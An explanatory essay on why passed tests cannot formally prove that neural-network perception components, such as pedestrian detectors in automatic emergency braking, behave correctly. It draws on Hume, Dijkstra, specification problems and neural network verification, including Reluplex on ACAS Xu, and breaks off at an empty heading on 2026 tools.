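# Why testing cannot formally justify learned components in safety-critical systems

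## Proof, testing and learned components: the background

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit someone on foot. A simple design has two parts. The first is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which takes images from a forward-facing camera, detects any pedestrian in view and outputs the distance, such as "pedestrian 20 metres ahead". The second is a short conventional program that uses this output and the car's speed to determine when to brake. A programmer wrote the program line by line, but engineers fitted the network to example images by machine learning, so the network is a *learned component*. It is also the car's *perception component* because it turns camera images into statements about the world.

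Engineers can prove programs like the braking program correct, but they rely largely on tests to trust the network. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked how much trust tests can justify, and what kind, and cars like this one have made the question practical.

By December 2026 carmakers had fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. A federal standard will require these systems to avoid pedestrians in a range of test scenarios. In November 2026 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed extending large carmakers' deadline to comply by two years, to September 2031. NHTSA's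 *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the extension to preliminary tests in which cars of model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

Engineers call a system *safety-critical* if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe's NASA overview of the field, begins with the examples of aircraft, cars and medical devices. The braking car described above can fail by missing a pedestrian or by making an emergency stop when no pedestrian is there. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar research system, SMIRK, which gets the distance from a radar and runs only in a driving simulator. The paper's hazard analysis calls the second failure "ghost braking" and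 rates both as potentially fatal. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has almost no chance to counteract a sudden stop. The designers therefore cannot make the system safe by having the network report a pedestrian whenever there is doubt.

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system will behave safely, together with the work of producing it. The draft international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a specific claim holds or will hold. For SMIRK, the top claim is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It is difficult to find grounds for such a claim when a neural network does the perceiving.

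### Training and held-out testing

A digital image is a grid of numbers. The network uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn these into other numbers, which give the position of a box around each supposed pedestrian and a confidence score for the box. The result depends on the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Engineers collect images and label each with the right answer, but nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. An algorithm then runs the network on a batch of these images and calculates a *loss*, a number that grows with the discrepancy between the network's outputs and the labels. It shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, then repeats the process with further batches for many thousands of steps.

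SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights in 191 layers. Its training images came from the simulator, where eight human figures each crossed or walked along a road in 616 scenarios, 4,928 in all. A network can reach a low loss on its training images by reproducing their peculiarities, so engineers hold some images back to test it. Borg and colleagues divided the images by figure. The network trained on two men and a woman, the developers checked their work on a second woman and a third man, and engineers from a different company ran the final test on a woman in business dress, a child and a construction worker. The final test therefore measured, among other things, whether a network trained on three adults would also detect a child.

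Such a test yields a rate, such as the false negative rate, which SMIRK's requirements limit to 7 per cent for the detector within 50 metres. A miss in one image need not delay the braking much, since the camera delivers ten images a second. Goodloe concludes that held-back examples support at best a statistical argument, on the ground that the system's response to unseen inputs "is not precisely defined". That wording is slightly loose, because the weights fix the response to every possible image. Engineers do lack a precise statement of what the response ought to be.

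### Deduction and induction

An inference is *deductive* if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. Suppose the braking program applies the brakes whenever the network reports a pedestrian whom the car will reach in less than four seconds, the threshold SMIRK uses. If the network reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the car is approaching at 10 metres per second, the car will reach the pedestrian in two seconds, so the program brakes. Accepting the premises and denying the conclusion would be a contradiction, so no amount of driving could make the inference more secure. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument of this kind *valid*, and *sound* if its premises are also true. The distinction matters because if the network reports a traffic cone as a pedestrian, the program still works as written, but the car brakes unnecessarily.

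In an *inductive* inference, the premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. An example is inferring that the detector will find the pedestrian in the next image because it found the pedestrian in each of 10,000 test images. Another 10,000 successes would make this conclusion more credible, but the inference would still not be deductive.

In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies inferences of this second kind, a question now known as the problem of induction. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument with the example of inferring that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because bread has done so until now. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish that assumption, since it is not contradictory to suppose that nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous. Experience cannot establish it either,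 since arguing that the assumption will hold because it has held so far relies on the same assumption. Hume thought that people draw such inferences out of habit, and that this habit may serve them better than reasoning would. Some philosophers accept that the problem has no solution. Others reply that a justification need only show the conclusion to be probable, which comes closest to what engineers attempt when they put a number on their test results.

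Engineers can accept Hume's general doubt about induction, since they also rely on induction about steel and brake fluid. With a detector, they have the more specific problem of judging which unobserved images resemble the observed ones *as far as the detector is concerned*, and human eyes are a poor guide to that. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin in the dark and varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. With the mannequin in black under the brighter of two lighting levels, the Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by 84 per cent on average. When the mannequin wore reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers to recognise a walking person, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed down at any lighting level. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin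 in every trial but one. Kidd and Spivey tested whole cars and do not report which of them use neural networks, so the result does not isolate a learned component, but it does show that a sensible extrapolation from one outfit to another can fail badly. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similarly mixed results from night tests by the motoring organisation of that name, in which high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others.

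### Dijkstra's remark

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave a famous account of the same gap in computer science. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases, so Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

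Taken literally, the remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a small finite set of inputs, trying them all amounts to a proof. A passed test also rules out a bug for the one input it used, at least if the component always gives the same output for the same input. Neither exception helps with a component that takes camera images. SMIRK's images have 752 × 480 pixels. If each pixel could take only 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images would have about 869,000 digits, compared with 17 for Dijkstra's 2<sup>54</sup>. Most of those images are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many images of roads to try. Grouping them helps only to a limited extent. For the braking tests, Borg and colleagues sorted the pedestrian scenarios into coarse classes of distance, speed, crossing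 angle and so on. This gave 2,430 combinations, from which they chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of classes.

Dijkstra concluded that engineers must reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. He did not conclude that correctness is out of reach. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he took a stricter position for programs, that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone.

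### The thesis

Let *f* be the learned component and *X* the set of inputs it may meet in its *operational domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is meant to work. Engineers test *f* on *n* inputs from *X*, and every output is acceptable. They want to conclude that *f* gives an acceptable output for every input in *X*. This does not follow if *X* contains even one untested input, because there is another possible component *g* that agrees with *f* on all *n* tests but gives an unacceptable output on the untested input. The engineers cannot tell from the test record alone whether they have built *f* or *g*. A single unacceptable output, however, is enough to prove that the universal claim is false.

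Hence the thesis: *tests can give strong grounds for believing that a learned component behaves correctly, and they can refute the claim that it always does, but passed tests do not entail correct behaviour on inputs that were not tested.*

One can always make the argument valid by adding a premise, for instance that the component handles untested inputs as it handled the tested ones. All the doubt then concerns that premise, which is Hume's assumption applied to one car and its camera.

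Test results can still support a claim that they cannot prove. In the trials of Kidd and Spivey, the Subaru hit the mannequin in 2 per cent of runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent, which gives a buyer some reason to prefer the Subaru for driving at night. We can calculate how much support a given number of tests provides, and that support is worryingly weak for systems that must fail extremely rarely.

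Learned components are not necessarily unsafe because they lack a proof of correctness. The lack of a proof reflects what engineers know, and an unproved detector may still perform very well. Pedestrian braking systems have brought safety gains without such a proof. Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier finding that these systems reduce police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent, although the benefit did not appear on unlit roads at night. The systems have also improved. AASHTO Journal reports that the rate of avoided impacts in AAA's night-time tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025.

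### What conventional software has besides tests

The argument about *f* and *g* applies to any component that engineers judge only by its outputs, whoever or whatever produced it. Engineers usually test conventional software too, rather than prove it correct. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, calls full formal rigour "usually impractical or even impossible", because programs are complex, knowledge of what users need is incomplete, and proof costs more than it is worth for most applications. Developers instead aim for software that is good enough for its purpose, and sometimes they fall short. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty configuration file, which was data rather than a program. The two halves of the braking car therefore cannot be distinguished by saying that one has a proof and the other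 has tests.

For critical conventional software, though, engineers have other evidence to reason from. Goodloe describes the practice in civil aviation. Engineers write down requirements and analyse the hazards, refine both into a specification, and show at each later step which requirement each piece of the design serves. Programmers follow conservative rules, such as a ban on recursion (a routine calling itself), to keep the code's behaviour predictable. For the most critical code, tests must also make every decision in the program, and every condition within it, come out both true and false. Engineers increasingly add mathematical proofs for parts of the system.

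The braking program's rule has two conditions, that the network reports a pedestrian and that the car will arrive in under four seconds. A reviewer who reads the rule can see that every possible input falls into one of four cases, and why a pedestrian at 19.7 metres gets the same treatment as one at 20 metres. Rounding errors near the threshold need separate care, but otherwise the program's text gives the reviewer a reason to apply the result of one test to inputs that nobody tried, which the test record did not.

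A network's weights can also be inspected, but reading them yields no such division into cases. Engineers have tried to imitate the aviation rule by choosing test images that activate every neuron (one of the simple units that make up the layers), but Goodloe judges this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) similarly concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* that the source code review and exhaustive coverage testing required by ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, do not carry over to networks with up to hundreds of millions of weights. Researchers also apply mathematical proof to networks, but a proof, like a review, needs a precise requirement to check the component against, and nobody knows how to write one for detecting pedestrians.

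## What a proof needs and why perception cannot supply it

A proof that a component is correct needs a model of the component, assumptions about its surroundings, and a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) applies this scheme to systems that contain machine learning. The model describes the component precisely enough to calculate what it will do. A program's source code usually serves as its model. The assumptions cover what the component depends on but does not control, such as the grip of the tyres. The specification states precisely which outputs, or which behaviour of the whole car, are acceptable. A verification tool or a person then works out whether the component meets the specification in every situation the assumptions allow. If it does not, the tool typically produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends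 in a violation.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, compresses the scheme into one line:

∀*i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

In words, for every input *i* in the set *I* of possible inputs, if *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, then the output *M*(*i*) satisfies the guarantee *G* for that input. A trained network supplies *M*, since its weights determine every output. For perception, the problem is mainly with *G*.

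### A proof of the braking program

The braking program applies the brakes if the network reports a pedestrian whom the car will reach in less than four seconds. Its specification has two clauses: the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian, and the program must never start braking unless the network reports one. The second clause follows directly from the program's text. The first needs some arithmetic and four assumptions:

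- The car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the pedestrian is standing still in its path.
- At most half a second passes before the brakes take hold. This covers the wait for the next camera image, the network's calculation and the build-up of brake pressure.
- From then on the car loses at least 6 metres per second of speed every second.
- The network reports the pedestrian, at the right distance.

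During the half-second delay the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres. It then takes 2.5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 7.5 metres per second, and so covers another 18.75 metres. The total is 26.25 metres. At this speed the four-second rule triggers the brakes 60 metres away, so a pedestrian who has been in view all along is safe, with more than 33 metres to spare. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the car still stops in time as long as at least 26.25 metres remain. (At exactly that distance it comes to rest just as it reaches the pedestrian, so a real design would add a margin.)

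Working through the proof also reveals a mistake in the rule. As the car slows down, the time it would need to reach the pedestrian soon exceeds four seconds, and the rule would then release the brakes. The programmer has to add that once the car starts braking, it keeps braking until it stops. A test might also have revealed this mistake, but only if someone had thought to run it.

The same argument works at other speeds. At *v* metres per second the car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop, and the rule gives it 4*v* metres. That is enough whenever *v* is 42 or less, so one inequality proves that the car can stop within the distance allowed at every speed up to 151 km/h, which no list of test drives could do.

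Suppose the network does not detect the pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away. The brakes take hold with 12.5 metres left, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. The program meets its specification and the arithmetic is right, but the fourth assumption is false.

### Specifying the detector

This proof requires the network to report every pedestrian in the car's path within 26.25 metres, at the right distance. The requirement describes the street clearly enough for someone to check it with a tape measure. But the network's input is a grid of pixels, 752 × 480 in SMIRK's case, so a proof about the network needs a statement about such grids. Someone would have to define the set of grids that show a pedestrian within 26.25 metres, and then prove that the network reports a pedestrian for every grid in the set.

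Nobody knows how to define the set of images that contain a pedestrian, except by pointing at examples. Seshia (2021) raises the same difficulty in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* by asking, "How do you specify 'a car'?" In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the pedestrian an "emergent phenomenon" when one starts from pixel values. The same grey value can belong to a coat or to the tarmac, and only the whole arrangement of pixels makes a figure.

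A definition of a pedestrian would have to cover some hard cases. A person in a bear costume is a pedestrian, although almost no pixels show a human outline. A shop window can reflect someone on the opposite pavement, so that a human figure appears where nobody is standing. An attentive driver may recognise someone half hidden behind a parked van from only the feet visible under the bumper, which take up a few dozen pixels. A person in a wheelchair also counts as a pedestrian, despite not being on foot.

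A committee could settle the wheelchair case by ruling that "pedestrian" includes wheelchair users. That would improve the wording of the requirement, but it would not specify which pixel arrays show a wheelchair user. The reflection is a harder problem because two different streets can produce the same image, so the image does not determine whether it belongs in the set. For example, a life-size photograph of a man on the back of a bus may produce exactly the same image as a man standing there. A radar or a sequence of images could often distinguish the two, but then the specification has to cover those inputs as well.

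Burton lists some of what "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make someone a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the network must find them, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Engineers can put numbers on most of these, but the first is harder to quantify. In a later talk, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) asks whether there is any consensus on what constitutes a pedestrian. One improvement Burton suggests is to require the detection of all obstacles, human or not. This solves the problem of the costume and the wheelchair but not the reflection, and it raises new questions about drifting plastic bags and clouds of steam, for which a car should not make an emergency stop.

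A proof that a system recognises traffic lights would need "contains a traffic light" to be written as a condition on numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives picking out traffic lights in a CAPTCHA (the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors) as a task that a designer can fairly easily describe precisely. CSET is contrasting it with tasks where designers struggle to say what they want at all. Such a description is precise enough for a person, who already knows what traffic lights look like, but that knowledge is not available in a proof.

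The difficulty comes from the missing specification, which is also why engineers turn to machine learning. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would face the same difficulty and would probably produce a worse detector.

### Training data as a specification

Perception components have labelled images in place of an explicit specification, and Burton and Herd treat these datasets as an implicit one. The idea is attractive because a set of *N* labelled images amounts to *N* small requirements, each giving the required output for one image, and a computer can check all of them in minutes.

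One problem with treating the training data as the specification is that it gives only finitely many requirements, one for each of the *N* labelled images. A component could meet all of them by storing every training image with its label, looking up each incoming image, and reporting an empty road when it finds no match. This component would be correct by that specification, but a car that relied on it would hit pedestrians because it would report an empty road for every new image.

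The labels are also sometimes wrong. Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can produce a high error rate, and that unconscious bias can concentrate the errors in particular classes of input. If an annotator overlooks a child at the edge of an image, a dataset treated as the specification requires the network to miss the child. Engineers who find the error will correct it by appealing to a standard outside the data, which shows that the data are only evidence about the specification. A simulator avoids this problem because it places the figures itself, so their positions are always known. However, Burton and Herd point out that simulated images carry a greater risk of not matching the real operating environment.

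The training data do not determine what a network should output for images that fall between the examples. For instance, averaging an image of an empty road, pixel by pixel, with an image of the same road with a pedestrian produces a translucent figure. Neither image's label settles whether the network should report that figure, and a real camera can record something similar through a dirty windscreen or in fog. The trained network still gives an answer for every such image, but nobody chose that answer, which is whatever the layers happen to compute.

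Engineers find it difficult to specify the dataset as well as the task. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mainly in cars and telecommunications. Six described a lack of requirements on how varied and complete the data should be. One recalled an instruction to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Ten interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but the questions are basic. Anyone specifying data for a pedestrian detector would want to settle the share of dark images early.

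### The specification paradox

In a 2023 talk, Burton called the resulting problem the "specification paradox". Arguing that a learned function is safe requires a detailed, measurable specification of what it must do. But engineers use learning for behaviour they cannot specify, with representative data in place of a specification, so it is unclear how they can define the conditions under which the function is safe.

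Burton also asks what follows from using data from the same distribution to answer the first question. If the collection team never photographed a wheelchair user, there will be none in the training images or in the test images set aside from the same collection. The network may then fail to detect wheelchair users without any effect on its test score. A written specification that mentioned wheelchair users would have exposed the gap. When the data serves as the specification, the same omission affects both the component and the test used to check it.

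Manino's *A Tale of Two Oracles* sharpens this argument by pointing out that testing a component exhaustively would require an *oracle*, something that supplies the right answer for any possible input. Anyone who had such an oracle could install it in the car instead of the learned component.

This argument is not quite valid. An oracle may exist and still be useless as a component. Human annotators, for instance, give the right answer for most images, but a car cannot wait several seconds for one of them to look. A specification also doesn't have to provide a way of finding the answer. The task of splitting a large number into its prime factors is easy to specify, because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but finding the factors is very hard. So we can have both a complete specification for a task and good reason to use learning for it.

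The paradox does apply to perception, because checking an answer there seems to be no easier than finding one. To check whether a box drawn on an image contains a pedestrian, one must recognise pedestrians. Annotators can do this one image at a time, which is enough for testing, but a proof requires a written condition for when a box contains a pedestrian, and that condition must cover all images.

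### Partial specifications

Engineers can still specify some requirements when a complete specification is impossible. Burton sorts these into four groups. Some describe the task, such as the sizes and distances of the objects to detect. Others limit the average error rate or the number of consecutive errors. Under robustness requirements, small changes in conditions such as lighting or sensor noise must not change the output. The fourth group covers the network's confidence scores, so that about 80 per cent of the objects reported with a confidence of 0.8, for example, should really be there. Seshia's list for learned components also includes invariance under geometric changes. Mirroring an image left to right, for instance, should also mirror the positions of the boxes around the pedestrians.

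These requirements are useful because a detector that breaks one has a demonstrable fault. They also let engineers find faults without labels, because nobody needs to know where the pedestrians are to see that the boxes in the mirrored image do not match.

But a detector that never reports anything passes the mirror check on every image. It is also perfectly robust, because no small change alters its output, and it has no wrong confidence scores, because it assigns none. To rule it out, engineers need a requirement that mentions pedestrians, such as a limit on the miss rate. To apply that limit, they need to know which images show pedestrians, which again requires labels and samples. The requirements that engineers can state purely in terms of pixels and outputs don't cover whether the detector finds pedestrians. Mathematicians can prove some of the robustness requirements for particular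 networks, but those proofs don't cover it either.

### People as the standard

Another approach uses human perception as the missing standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's either. An experiment can then measure how much frost a picture can have before people stop recognising the car, which replaces the unanswerable question of what a car looks like.

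Hu and colleagues measured visual change on a scale from 0, for changes that people cannot see or that improve the picture, to 1, where all the visual information is gone. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness, and showed them to about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant had to say whether it contained a car. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the point on the scale at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, that point was 0.84. A vision component must therefore be at least as accurate within that range of frost as it is on the original photographs. A second requirement compares the component's answers before and after the change, and needs no labels.

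None of the 13 image classifiers that they checked met the requirements at 95 per cent confidence. This is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because to pass, a model had to do measurably better on the altered images, and one whose accuracy did not change at all would usually have failed. For ResNet50, for example, noise lowered the accuracy from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, a drop smaller than the statistical uncertainty in measuring it. The evidence is stronger against the models that worked on very small pictures, some of which lost as much as eight percentage points. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 14 kinds of change, found that the gap between networks and people was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

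The human standard has a more basic limit as a specification, which is that it does not define correctness. Its accuracy requirement is only that accuracy must not drop when the images are altered. In an example by Hu and colleagues, a network satisfies this requirement by classifying one of three original photographs correctly and a third of the brightened or darkened versions. The requirement also concerns averages over a population of images, which Hu and colleagues check by sampling, and the thresholds do not carry over from one population to another. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the collection of small pictures. The experiments covered only the recognition of cars, and only changes to the picture as a whole. The method has no threshold for the bear costume, because an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian is not a change to a picture.

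### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues suggest that when a learned component such as the detector is too hard to specify formally, doing so "may be unnecessary". They propose that engineers specify the whole system instead, because its requirement is easy to write: while the car is moving, its distance from every object must always exceed some minimum. They write this as a short formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at all times or at some time. The formula contains the positions of the car and the object but not the network's inputs or outputs.

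The stopping-distance proof has the same form, and its specification (the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian) does not mention pixels either. Another advantage of a specification for the whole car is that it separates errors that matter from errors that do not. Seshia describes a simulated emergency braking system in which one misclassification was of no concern and another was a hazard.

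But a *proof* that the car keeps its distance needs an assumption about what the network does. In the braking example, the assumption was that the network reports the pedestrian at the right distance. The specification is now easy to write, but the proof depends on an assumption that, for the reasons above, nobody can prove. Contracts between the parts of a system can make that assumption weaker and easier to manage, but they do not remove it.

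A proof also needs a model of the surroundings. Seshia and colleagues concede that it may be impossible even to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. If engineers are cautious and allow any behaviour at all in the model, they get many false alarms. For example, if a pedestrian can appear two metres in front of the bumper at any moment, no moving car is safe in the model, however good its detector.

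### Missing requirements in industry

Carmakers must rely on the requirements they can write, and recent evidence suggests that they often do not write even those. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, mostly about work in the Swedish car industry. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that developers leave incomplete, ambiguous or out of date, and that cause trouble later.

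They describe a pattern of unwritten requirements that bears directly on proof. Perception systems used to detect objects and now also predict where the objects will go. Each new ability brings expectations about how accurate a prediction must be over time and how quickly it must arrive, which developers assume but do not write down. Acceptance criteria and test coverage are then missing, and the inconsistencies surface during validation. Retraining makes this worse, because the network's behaviour changes faster than the documents that describe it. One machine learning engineer said the main requirement was to make sure that any loss of performance "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This is a sensible way to choose between two versions of a network, but it is not a specification, because a version can meet it without being good enough.

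The interviews support a modest conclusion, as the sample is small and the idea of debt is partly the researchers' own framing. But they separate two problems that are easy to confuse. A company that has not written down a limit on reaction time could still do so, but no amount of diligence will produce a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels.

### Fetzer's objection

An older argument counts against drawing such a sharp line between the program and the network. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the notion of proving programs correct rests on an equivocation. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can reason about deductively, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause of physical effects, which no deduction can guarantee. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs is "not even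 a theoretical possibility".

For the braking car, the objection is that the proof shows only that a car with certain properties stops within 26.25 metres. Whether the actual car has those properties is an empirical question. Its brakes may fade, and a faulty chip may execute the program wrongly. Engineers know that the car slows by 6 metres per second every second only because they have measured it on some roads on some days and extrapolated. Trust in the program therefore also rests on induction, and the proof seems to give the program no special standing over the network.

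The article made people angry. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's goals and denied that program verification is meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer insisted in a later online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides nearly agreed on the point relevant here, which is that a proof establishes a conditional statement and only observation can show that its conditions hold in a particular car.

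The proof turns one vague question, whether the car will stop, into several definite ones that engineers can check separately. They can measure the delay with a clock and the deceleration on a test track. They know from physics which circumstances affect the result, such as water, worn tyres and a heavy load, and roughly by how much. If the deceleration on a wet road turns out to be 3 metres per second per second, they can put the new number into the same formula and get a stopping distance of 45 metres.

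This reply is limited because nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete. A car that slows by 6 metres per second every second on level ground slows by only about 5 on a one-in-ten descent, so it needs about 30 metres to stop from the same speed. An engineer who measured the brakes on a flat track could easily overlook this. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue that no one can describe the operational domain completely, since anything physically possible can happen in it. Their examples for motorways include pedestrians, whom designers may forget because the law forbids them to be there.

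The assumption about the network is also explicit, and engineers can test it separately, but the results are harder to generalize. When a car brakes well at 50 km/h and at 60, physics gives engineers a reason to expect that it will brake well at 55, but they have no comparable theory for a detector.

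## What verification of neural networks proves

Once training ends, a network's weights stay the same, so the network is a fixed mathematical function that mathematicians can prove theorems about. A typical theorem states that the output meets a certain condition for every input in a given region. Programs called *verifiers* search for a proof of such a statement, or for an input that violates it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers and describes VNN-LIB, a common language for writing down the properties they check.

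### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which could be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has two hidden units and one output, *y*, which could be a confidence score:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The hidden units are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Suppose the requirement is that *y* is at least 0.7 whenever both pixels are close to mid-grey, between 0.4 and 0.6. There are infinitely many such pairs of pixel values, so no list of tests can prove that the network meets the requirement.

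The simplest method carries ranges through the network layer by layer. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 and *h*₂. Hence *y* is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This proves that *y* never falls below 0.6, but it does not show whether *y* meets the requirement of 0.7.

An exact method looks at each ReLU's two possible states separately. Two units give four cases, and in each of them *y* is a simple linear formula whose lowest value is easy to find:

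| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | *y* | Lowest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 1 | 1 |
| positive | zero or negative | 1 − *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.8 |
| zero or negative | positive | 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.8 |
| positive | positive | 2 − 2*x*₁ | 0.8 |

The true minimum is 0.8, so the requirement holds. Calculating with ranges gave a lower figure because it treated *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent. They cannot both equal 0.2 at once, because *h*₁ equals 0.2 only when the second pixel is at 0.4, and *h*₂ only when it is at 0.6.

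The computation needed for exact solving grows quickly, because *n* ReLUs can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Verifiers therefore improve the bounds in two main ways. One is to cut the input region into pieces. If *x*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.5, *h*₁ is at most 0.2 and *h*₂ at most 0.1. If it is between 0.5 and 0.6, the two limits swap. Either way *y* is at least 0.7, so a single cut proves the requirement. Four pieces would raise the lower bound to 0.75, and further cuts would bring it arbitrarily close to 0.8 without reaching it.

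The other way is to bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of a number. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) never exceeds 0.5*z* + 0.1. Adding this bound for both units gives *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ − 0.3, because *x*₂ cancels out. So *y* is at least 1.3 − *x*₁, which is at least 0.7. This proves the requirement without any cuts, because the linear bounds preserve how each unit depends on the pixel they share.

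### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

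Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient to prove that the networks had no faults between the tested points. Each ReLU has two cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. They showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so they expected any method to be slow in the worst case. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, starts with values that may break the rule of some ReLUs, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

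Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks they applied to, taking about eight hours of computing for one and three and a half for the other. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table, a fault that had already shown up in simulations and that the developers planned to fix by retraining.

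This case is favourable for verification mainly because the inputs are physical quantities. "The intruder is close and directly ahead" can be written as ranges for five numbers, and an aviation expert can judge whether the ranges are right. The networks also don't have to perceive anything, since sensors have already located the intruder. In the braking car, they correspond to the braking program, which takes a reported distance as input.

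Even so, one property turned out to be wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow, and Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The theorems also cover only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it stays clear of others. That is a question about the whole system, and Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for such questions.

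### The tools in 2026

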